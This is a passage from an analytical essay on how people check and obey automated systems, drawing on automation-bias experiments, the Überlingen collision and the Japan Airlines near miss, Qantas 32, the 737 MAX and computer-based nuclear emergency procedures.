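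A check can also exist only on paper. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the required torque (the turning force for tightening a part) and then watch over the assembler's shoulder as the assembler applied it. Swain and Guttmann saw the inspector ask the assembler what the figure should be. The assembler then turned the wrench while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. The records would still have shown that a second person had inspected the work.

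How much dependence to assume in a given case remains guesswork. Yang and Park point out that the values in the handbook's formulas had no documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. To estimate dependence from data, they studied the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. On a scale from 0% (the two errors are independent) to 100% (the second error is certain after the first), their estimates for eight pairs of actions ran from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions, and the 100% estimate rests on one. The data also concern successive actions by one person, not one person checking another.

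The NRC has since developed a different model, in which analysts examine how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. That seems more useful than choosing one of five labels. For example, an analyst could ask whether the second checker sees the first one's approval before looking at the work.

People have long worried that workers become careless once they know that someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann argue that the carelessness would have to be extreme: if the checker misses 10% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many before the check did more harm than good. But a check that misses half the errors does net harm once the worker makes more than twice as many. A generator cannot grow careless in this way, but its deployer can install a less accurate one because people will be checking its output. If they miss 30% of errors, the benefit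 of the check is gone once the generator makes a little over three times as many errors as the one that would otherwise have been installed.

### A second person, an order and a prompt

Skitka tested several obvious remedies in a second experiment for NASA. It used the same simulated flying task as the first, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

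Skitka also varied what the crews learned beforehand. One group heard that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another that they *must*. A third group was told to verify every directive and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. Two people who each missed 31% independently would together miss about 10%, or roughly 0.6 events, so a pair that worked well should have done clearly better than one person. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their arithmetic, or may have left the watching to the pilot. They also could not press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to persuade the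 pilot to act in time. Students doing arithmetic are more like a colleague who has agreed to "keep an eye on" someone else's screen than like a trained airline crew.

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect either. It appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, so it did not indicate which ones needed attention.

Only the training changed behaviour, and it affected only commission errors. Crews who were told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews told they must verify and 2.59 for crews taught about the errors. Skitka concludes that the order to verify did not work and the explanation did. The claim about the order is too strong, because crews given the order averaged about half an error fewer, and a study with about 32 crews per group could easily miss a real benefit of that size. Skitka also reports that the explanation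 worked better than the order alone, but the published averages and spreads make this look doubtful. The gap between 3.31 and 2.59 is only about one and a half times the typical chance variation in such a gap.

The advantage over ordinary training is more convincing. Even so, the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed unannounced events as often as everyone else. It makes sense that their training helped with directives but not with unannounced events, because a directive gives a trained person a moment to check, whereas catching an unannounced event would require watching the gauges all the time.

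### Making people answer for the result

If people check less because the machine seems to share the responsibility, one remedy is to make clear that they will have to account for what they do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help in the same way. People who have to answer for speed have, if anything, a reason to check less, and many workplaces measure speed more closely than accuracy.

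Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier and colleagues made some of them accountable in the experiment with the false engine fire, their performance did not change significantly. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Some of these pilots may also have been in the false-fire experiment. This evidence is only a correlation, so it does not show that organisations would reduce errors by instilling a feeling of accountability. Careful people may both check more and feel more accountable, and pilots probably arrive with a strong sense of responsibility that an experimenter can do little to increase.

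Two smaller studies give limited support for accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who picked out targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. Those expecting an interview shared resources differently and had different scores from the others, but did not report feeling significantly more prepared to justify themselves. Wilkins told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which gave them less reason to try than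 people usually have. The game also measured cooperation, not whether people caught errors.

Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. He or she also cites a review of research that didn't involve machines, which found that accountability works best when people learn before they decide that they will be held accountable. Blaming an executor after an accident comes too late to improve the check that person made. It might still make colleagues more careful, but none of these experiments tested that.

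In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Each participant first received general information about the dashboard, a warning that the system could make errors, or a reminder that the decision was their responsibility. The warning increased checking but the reminder did not, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this is a correlation.

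The contrast with the 2000 experiment is smaller than it looks. People who expect to justify their accuracy to someone else have a reason to prepare, while a reminder of responsibility is only a statement that nobody has to follow up. People given Kupfer and colleagues' warning or Skitka's training also learned something about how the machine goes wrong, which gave them an idea of what to look for. Just telling people that the aid can fail is not enough, since the aided students in Skitka's first experiment had been told that too.

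### Confidence displays, forced reflection and planted errors

A better prompt would appear only when there is reason to doubt the machine. McGuirl and Sarter tried this in their icing study by showing some pilots a continually updated display of the system's confidence in its diagnosis. These pilots stalled less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse their response when it was not working. The display helps pilots detect errors because it singles out the doubtful cases. However, this depends on the system's confidence being lower when its diagnosis is wrong, and high confidence in a wrong diagnosis makes matters worse.

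Other designs force people to think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were simply given a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a deployer that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may remove the most effective safeguard.

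Deciding first also makes the check more independent, since the executor forms a view before the machine can influence it. But it takes more time, and an executor who cannot do the task alone cannot form a view first. Meta's engineer could hardly have written down the right fix before reading the agent's answer.

People can miss errors because they rarely encounter them, and planting errors helps with this. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people on a process-control simulation with an automated diagnostic aid, and let some of them see the aid fail during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Airport security also plants errors during real work, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags so that screeners regularly have something to find.

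A deployer could plant errors in procedures to measure how often its checkers miss them, provided that it can intercept the wrong procedures before they take effect. Otherwise it has to guess the miss rate. If it plants 50 errors and the executors carry out 15 of them, the miss rate for errors of that kind is about 30%. The rate for real errors may be higher, because people who write test errors tend to write errors that people can find.

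### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that the person carrying out the procedure can still tell a right step from a wrong one. That ability may fade once the machine does most of the work.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced a system that highlights growths in the bowel. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching hard rather than the ability to recognise a growth. Either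 loss is equally bad for the patient, but a habit is probably easier to restore.

Some skills fade more than others without practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots handled the controls and scanned the instruments fairly well, even when they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need those skills to detect and diagnose problems, so a pilot who passes a test of manual flying may still be poorly prepared to catch the computer's mistake.

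Something similar may happen with language models. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when the advice later turned out to be wrong. A deployer that measured its executors' miss rate only when it introduced the generator may therefore now be underestimating it.

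## When pilots must obey the machine and when they must judge

When two aircraft are seconds from colliding, pilots must follow the collision-avoidance computer at once, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Aviation authorities require this because checking takes time, and a pilot who checks will sometimes reject a correct instruction. In most other emergencies, pilots have to decide for themselves whether the procedure on the screen fits the situation.

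### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard aircraft computer that works independently of ground controllers. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and uses the replies to calculate when each aircraft will be closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two stages of warning for aircraft above 20,000 feet.

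About 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic", which is a *traffic advisory*. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre.

At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilot should respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can raise the commanded speed to 2,500 feet per minute or, in some circumstances, reverse the commands.

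A simple calculation shows how much depends on both crews. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude when the commands come, 35 seconds before they meet. Each pilot takes five seconds to respond, which leaves 30 seconds at 25 feet per second (ignoring the time it takes to build up speed):

- If both obey, they pass 2 × 25 × 30 = 1,500 feet apart.
- If one obeys and the other stays level, they pass 750 feet apart.
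- If one obeys and the other does the opposite at the same rate, they collide.

So a pilot who ignores the command halves the separation, and a pilot who does the opposite removes it.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren, from Moscow to Barcelona. Its course crossed that of a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, and both planes were at 36,000 feet.

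One controller in Zurich, who worked for the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, was handling both planes while his colleague rested. He also had to guide a late arrival into another airport, using a second screen about ten feet away. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and rang three times without getting through.

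The last minute went as follows, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators:

- **21:34:42** Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic".
- **21:34:49** The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
- **21:34:56** The Tupolev's pilot starts down. At the same moment TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's captain obeys.
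- **21:34:59** A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down.
- **21:35:03** The controller repeats the order, then gives the other aircraft's position as to the right. It is on the left.
- **21:35:10** TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster.
- **21:35:19** The Boeing crew reports its descent to the controller, who is busy with the late arrival.
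- **21:35:24** TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot again says that it says "climb".
- **21:35:32** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The copilot noticed the conflict within three seconds and correctly judged how to respond. But he had no official function on that flight, and the instructor had already decided which instruction to follow.

When the Tupolev's crew disobeyed TCAS, they were following the controller, as they had been taught to do. The plane's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow TCAS against a controller's instructions. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put the TCAS advisory first. According to the FAA's study,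 the investigators concluded that each crew had acted as it was trained to.

The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev crew descending against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS, and Skyguide managers, who had for years tolerated a single controller working at night.

The design of TCAS also played a part. *TCAS* version 7.0 could reverse its commands if one crew did the wrong thing, but not while the aircraft were both climbing or both descending within 100 feet of each other. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an account of a similar case, explains that this restriction prevented a reversal at Überlingen. So the system kept directing the Boeing to descend alongside the Tupolev. Version 7.1 fixed the problem.

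### The near miss in Japan and the rule that followed

Aviation authorities had already had a warning on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a trainee controller confused their flight numbers. The trainee meant to tell flight 958 to descend but told flight 907 instead. TCAS then commanded flight 907 to climb and flight 958 to descend. The captain of flight 907 kept descending, while the captain of flight 958 obeyed TCAS and also descended. According to the Supreme Court of Japan, flight 907 finally dived and passed about ten metres below flight 958, and 57 people were injured.

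The captain had heard the command and had reasons for rejecting it. He could see the other aircraft and thought he could avoid it by eye. He did not know whether it had a working TCAS and would descend. He was also already descending, with the engines at idle, and feared that a climb in thin air might stall his aircraft. There was no danger of a stall, but nobody had given crews adequate information about this.

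His reasoning shows why even a calm, experienced pilot's judgment is a poor guide here. Whether it was safe to keep descending depended mostly on what the other captain would do, which he could not know. TCAS had already coordinated the two aircraft by giving the other captain the complementary command.

Japanese investigators did not send their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, until a few weeks after Überlingen. ICAO then changed its procedures, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

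American guidance lets crews decline to follow an advisory if they believe that complying would endanger the flight, or if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it. Crews can also switch off the commands and keep only the traffic warnings in some situations, such as after an engine failure. But IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international associations of pilots and controllers, says that a pilot who does not follow an advisory must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots should also not assume the aircraft they see is the one on the display. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller should stop giving instructions.

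This is a sensible way to limit discretion. In the calculation above, if one pilot stays level, the other crew can still create 750 feet of separation, so a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken manoeuvre.

### Whom the courts convicted

The controller at Überlingen never stood trial. In 2004 a man whose wife and children died in the crash killed him at his home. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees, and in September 2007 a court near Zurich convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter. *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* records one-year suspended prison sentences for three managers and a suspended fine for the leader of the maintenance project. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who was on a break, partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice.

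That practice did not excuse the managers. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that the judge held they had failed to take enough care by leaving one controller in charge. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports the judge's reply that none of the accused could excuse themselves by saying someone else could have prevented the disaster.

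After the Japanese near miss, a Tokyo court acquitted the trainee controller and the supervising instructor, but a higher court convicted both in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010 by four votes to one. The instructor received a suspended 18-month sentence and the trainee a suspended 12-month sentence. Both lost their jobs, and The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) reported that they were the first controllers held criminally responsible for a near collision. Prosecutors did not pursue the captain, citing a lack of evidence.

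The judges disagreed about whether the captain's decision broke the causal link between the controllers' mistake and the injuries. The majority held that it did not. They found nothing abnormal about his decision, because no rule specified which command had priority and the controller's instruction had strongly influenced him. They concluded that the controllers were guilty but, given the missing rule, should not bear all the responsibility. Justice Ryuko Sakurai dissented. She argued that disobeying a device that sends two aircraft in opposite directions is extremely dangerous, and that the controllers, who had no display showing what TCAS had commanded, could not have been expected to foresee it. She blamed the authorities and the airline for failing to make the priority clear and train pilots accordingly.

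The dissent is more persuasive about where the system failed, though the majority has a point that controllers who knew how TCAS worked could foresee a conflict with it. The majority's reasoning also implies that the new rule should move responsibility towards the pilot. If the captain's decision was normal because no rule gave the advisory priority, the same decision would be harder to call normal today.

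Sakurai also took seriously the worry that prosecutions make people hide their mistakes. FlightGlobal reported that IFATCA condemned the ruling for this reason. A concurring judge, Koji Miyakawa, rejected the argument that sparing the controllers would make flying safer. Neither side had much evidence about how a conviction changes what controllers report.

### How often pilots obey

Pilots do not reliably follow the rule, even though it is clear. A 2020 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, examined a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. It found that pilots were correctly following only 38% of advisories after eight seconds. In about a third of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

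The second figure is alarming but misleading. In the revised edition, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, scored the same events in two ways. The original method looks at the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds. The newer one allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed, and counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft has moved further in the wrong direction since the command. The results at eight seconds differ greatly:

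| Response | Original method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | no separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the "opposite" responses involved a command to level off. Aircraft given that command were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. If a pilot climbing at that rate takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb by the expected 480 or so feet per minute each second, the aircraft is still climbing at roughly 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The original method can therefore give a poor rating to a pilot who responded correctly.

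The newer method is fairer, and the airline association IATA recommends it and planned to add it to its data service for airlines in 2025. But even under this method, pilots scored poorly on commands to climb or descend, which coordination between aircraft depends on. About 30% correctly followed a command to climb and 34% a command to descend, and nearly a quarter in each group did not respond within eight seconds.

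The study has other limits. The radar data arrive every four seconds and give only approximate vertical speeds. Aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart when pilots followed a "descend" command and 60 feet apart when they did the opposite, but these averages come from only four cases and two cases. Michalski and Drozdowski also did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Compliance was poor at high altitude too, so the common explanation that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft is probably incomplete. Pilots may also delay levelling off until they reach the altitude the controller assigned, which would be a milder form of what happened at Überlingen.

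Pilots in a simulator have shut down a healthy engine because of a computer's false warning, yet pilots in the air can be slow to obey a correct resolution advisory. These advisories are rare, come without notice and often contradict a plan that a controller has approved, which may explain the slow response. People can rely too much on one machine and too little on another, so a deployer cannot assume that staff who trust its systems in general will obey a particular command.

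### When the autopilot flies the command

If pilots respond slowly, one solution is to automate the response. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the guidance symbols that show a pilot how to steer. If the autopilot is on, it flies the commanded climb or descent; otherwise the pilot follows the guidance by hand. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and take over at any time.

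IFALPA and IFATCA advise pilots with such a system to leave the autopilot on and watch the manoeuvre closely. This should reduce late and weak responses, and it also makes the other aircraft's crew safer. But the pilot no longer carries out the manoeuvre and instead has to notice any autopilot error during a rare event that lasts about half a minute. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, so it would be unreasonable to hold the pilot responsible for the manoeuvre in the same way as one who flew it by hand. The pilot can still be at fault for disconnecting the autopilot without a good reason, or for failing to step in when it is plainly not following the command.

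### Qantas flight 32

Automatically obeying the machine would have been a bad idea on Qantas flight 32. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 failed shortly after take-off from Singapore, and fragments tore into the left wing and fuselage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013) describes significant damage to the electrical, hydraulic and other systems.

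The aircraft's computer displayed a long series of fault messages, each with its own procedure. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* lists messages about the brakes, the fuel system and the centre of gravity, among others. The crew considered returning to Singapore immediately or climbing, but decided to hold at their altitude while they worked through the messages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two check captains, who assess other pilots. The crew landed the plane, and everyone on board survived.

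The crew followed most of the procedures. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described how they declined the computer's instruction to move fuel between tanks because they could not tell which parts of the fuel system were intact. A fuel imbalance would normally justify a transfer, but after this kind of damage, it could have sent good fuel into a leaking tank.

The designers of each procedure had assumed one fault in an otherwise working aircraft. They could not have written a procedure for every combination of faults, and the computer could not judge which procedures still made sense together. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, a NASA study based on accident reports, simulator sessions and interviews with crews, found that such gaps are common. On Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more, but the aircraft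 crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed a smell, so a crew that insisted on finishing the checklists in that situation would run out of time.

Burian's cases also show the danger of improvising. On Alaska Airlines flight 261, the crew completed the checklists for a jammed stabiliser, the movable tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, and then kept trying to fix it. This apparently made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed. In 1996 a flight engineer responded to an air-conditioning fault from memory and opened a valve that should have been closed according to the checklist. The cabin lost pressure and three people in the cockpit briefly lost consciousness. Qantas 32 is therefore a good argument for letting crews depart from a procedure when they have a specific reason to think it does not fit and time to discuss it, but not for letting them ignore procedures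 generally.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, safety depended on pilots stopping the automation when it went wrong. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor readings were wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

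Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would notice the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't, correct it with the controls, and if necessary carry out an existing checklist that cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the pilots did not face the other alarms it would set off, such as a false stall warning and disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed readings. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance was based on a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten.

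Four seconds is short even for a pilot who knows what is wrong. The pilots of the Lion Air flight had no description of MCAS in their manuals, so they had to work out from conflicting alarms that they needed a checklist written for a problem that looked different. Burian had described this difficulty long before. In simulators, crews who saw a low oil pressure warning often began the oil pressure checklist when the engine had stopped. In March 2000, a damaged vane outside an earlier 737 gave its crew conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and they found no checklist for the situation.

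The Indonesian report on Lion Air listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing's assumptions, the reliance on one sensor and the missing information about MCAS. Others concerned a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor records of a similar problem on the previous flight. Another was the crew's difficulty in managing the alarms, the checklist and their communication. The Ethiopian report blamed MCAS, and the US board objected that it had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Both can be right, because a design that depends on the crew making no mistakes is unsafe even if another crew would have avoided the mistakes this one made.

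### What justifies a duty to obey

The cases can be compared by asking what an organisation gains and loses when it lets the executor refuse. Let *e* be the share of commands that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong commands that the executor would catch, and *r* the share of correct commands that he or she would mistakenly refuse or carry out too late. Let *W* be the harm from following a wrong command and *R* the harm from refusing a correct one. Discretion does more good than harm only if

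*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *R*

Suppose 1% of commands are wrong, the pilot would catch 70% of those, and obeying a wrong command is as harmful as refusing or delaying a correct one. Discretion is then worthwhile only if the pilot refuses or delays fewer than about 7 in 1,000 correct commands. If damage to the aircraft makes 20% of commands wrong, discretion is worthwhile even if the pilot refuses or delays up to about 17% of the correct ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same reasoning can justify giving a pilot no discretion in one emergency and wide discretion in another.

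Four conditions favour a duty to obey, and each changes a different part of the formula:

- **Little time.** The executor catches fewer errors and makes more mistaken refusals. The shortage has to come from the situation itself. A deadline that the deployer sets for convenience is a reason to change the deadline.
- **Better information.** If the machine knows something important that the executor cannot find out, the executor's disagreement is weak evidence that the command is wrong. On flight 907, the captain could not find out what the other captain would do.
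- **Coordination.** When other people act on the assumption that the executor will obey, refusing a correct command does more harm, because it also defeats what they are doing.
- **Tested reliability.** Wrong commands must be rare in the conditions in which people will have to obey them, including conditions with several faults.

TCAS meets all four reasonably well. The procedures on Qantas 32 failed at least two of them, since the crew had time and the damage went beyond anything the procedures allowed for. The crew also had information the computer could not use, such as the likelihood that a whole group of systems had failed for the same reason.

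A shortage of time is not enough to justify obeying the machine. Pilots of the 737 MAX had only seconds, but the machine was acting on a false reading, so deferring to it would have been fatal. Unless testing has shown that a machine is reliable, a lack of time is a reason to redesign it so that no one has to decide in seconds. The need for coordination is not enough by itself either, because two crews can follow a bad plan together.

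### Who takes on responsibility when obedience is required

A pilot who must obey a command cannot fairly be held responsible for whether it was right. That responsibility passes to the regulator, the airline and the manufacturer, who decided that pilots should obey or made the system seem reliable enough for that. They can test thousands of encounters in advance, whereas the pilot sees only one and has half a minute. If TCAS sends an aircraft the wrong way and its pilot follows the command correctly, the fault should be sought in the software, the testing and the rule that pilots must obey.

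The pilot still has to carry out the command promptly and correctly, tell the controller, and recognise the exceptions. A duty to obey doesn't excuse someone who obeys when they can plainly see that doing so would be disastrous, such as a pilot whose aircraft would hit a mountain.

Vague exceptions can shift responsibility back to the pilot. At the time of the Japanese near miss, the airline's manual required captains to follow an advisory immediately unless they judged it dangerous. An airline with such a rule can blame a captain for disobeying a correct advisory or for obeying a wrong one, since in both cases the captain could have judged differently. An organisation that wants obedience should specify in advance when people may disobey, train them to recognise those circumstances, and support anyone who follows the rule when the machine turns out to be wrong.

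Organisations must also ensure that people who receive conflicting commands have a rule for choosing between them. The Tupolev's crew received opposite orders from a controller and a computer, and their manual favoured the wrong one. Authorities that leave such a conflict unresolved leave the choice to the people with the least time to make it, and should bear much of the responsibility for what those people choose.

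The same reasoning applies when a maker relies on people to disobey or override its machine. Boeing counted the pilots' response as one of the protections against a fault in MCAS, so it was responsible for showing that ordinary crews could respond in time with the training and information they actually had.

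## Operators who follow procedures from a screen or a script

Crews in nuclear control rooms usually have more time to question a step than pilots on a collision course, and several trained people to do it. But when an emergency shuts down the reactor, they must still work through the plant's emergency operating procedures in order. Other people, such as those who answer calls to health helplines, follow scripts with far less knowledge of what the scripts are for.

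### How a computer-based procedure works

A typical emergency procedure has two columns. The left column gives an action or a condition to check, and the right column gives an alternative if the expected response does not occur. With a paper procedure, the shift supervisor reads each step aloud, operators at the control boards report the readings, and the supervisor decides which column applies.

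A computer-based procedure automates much of this work. The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), by Emilie Roth and John O'Hara, describes the system that Westinghouse designed for the Beznau plant in Switzerland. The software takes readings from the plant's computer, evaluates the step, and shows the supervisor the result and the data behind it. If the plant has not met the condition, the right-hand column appears. The software then offers the next step or a move to another procedure, and the supervisor clicks to accept. It also monitors conditions that apply throughout the emergency, which a supervisor using paper has to remember.

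The software cannot operate any equipment. When a step requires an action, the supervisor tells an operator, who carries it out at the board. Two people therefore share the executor's role, and the one who turns the switch may not have seen the screen. The supervisor can override the software at any time and go to any step in any procedure.

Supervisors at Beznau said they worked faster and more accurately with the system than with paper. This is plausible because the software, like an electronic cockpit checklist, keeps track of the crew's place in the procedure. But it can only evaluate the conditions its designers specified, and paper procedures already worked poorly in emergencies their writers had not foreseen.

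### Emergencies that the paper procedures did not fit

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. The crews used paper procedures, and the researchers had chosen emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover.

In one scenario, coolant leaked from the reactor's main circuit into a system that normally removes heat after a shutdown. The plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but crews could reach it only if they found radiation in a neighbouring building at one particular step. The researchers timed the leak so that the radiation would appear after that step. As a result, eight of the nine crews had no official way to reach the procedure they needed and no reason under the rules to go back.

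All nine crews eventually found the problem anyway. Five became suspicious because the reactor was losing coolant quickly, but pressure and humidity in the containment building were not rising as they would after an ordinary leak. The others noticed signs that an ordinary leak could not explain, such as a ruptured relief tank. Most crews then worked out which pipes could have fed the tank, often using plant drawings.

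Meanwhile, someone had to keep following the main procedure, because cooling the plant would limit the damage from the leak. In this scenario and a similar one at the other plant, six crews split up, with some members searching for the leak while the rest continued with the procedure. They started the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten crews that alternated between the two tasks. The crews chose how to organise themselves, so those that split up may have been better crews to begin with.

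In another scenario, crews lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor and restored it by an unusual route. Under the rules, they then had to return to an earlier procedure, where one step would have closed the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached the step left the valves open. This was an easy decision, although Roth and colleagues mention an anecdote about a crew that undid its own recovery this way during a training exercise.

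A later, harder step required crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor, if the pressure was below a set value. All seven crews that reached the step had pressure below that value, but they decided against injection because they thought their own rapid cooling of the plant had caused the drop. Five were right, but the other two also had a leaking valve and needed injection. One of those two crews started it later, when another warning sign appeared. The other had still not recognised the leak when the exercise ended, though four of its five members knew the scenario in advance and did not help with the diagnosis.

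Operators also worried about what would happen to them if they departed from the rules. One crew saw the water level in a tank called the pressuriser fall below the limit for starting injection. The technical adviser said injection would do no good. The supervisor agreed but added that "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here." They compromised by watching the level and agreeing to inject if it did not recover. About three minutes later it was back above the limit.

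### Three wrong turns on the screen

In 1997, Roth and O'Hara watched five Beznau crews during their first week of simulator training with the new system. The software misdirected a crew on three occasions.

The first concerned the conditions for stopping safety injection, one of which was that a certain reading should be "stable or increasing". The reading was falling slightly because the plant was cooling down, so the software kept showing that the crew had not met the condition. The crew went through the same loop of steps twice. Then the shift engineer, who keeps an overview of the plant, judged from other displays that injection was no longer necessary. The crew discussed it, checked again, agreed to restart injection if the plant needed it, and turned injection off.

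In the earlier study, crews using paper procedures had faced the same wording, applied to the pressure in the steam generators. Operators had learned to count falling pressure as "stable" if they were deliberately cooling the plant. In one scenario, six crews had falling pressure, and four of them counted it as stable. The paper procedures allowed that judgement, but the software's designers had turned the wording into a fixed test.

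On the second occasion, the software advised a crew to cool the reactor faster. The limit was 55 degrees per hour, and the software compared it with the average rate over the past hour. The operators at the boards objected because the recent trend showed that the plant was already cooling at more than 60 degrees per hour. An hourly average can hide a recent increase. Suppose the plant cools at 20 degrees per hour for 45 minutes and then at 80 degrees per hour for 15 minutes. It has cooled by 15 + 20 = 35 degrees over the hour, which looks safe. But if it continues at the new rate for another half hour, the figure for the past hour becomes 5 + 60 = 65 degrees, which is over the limit.

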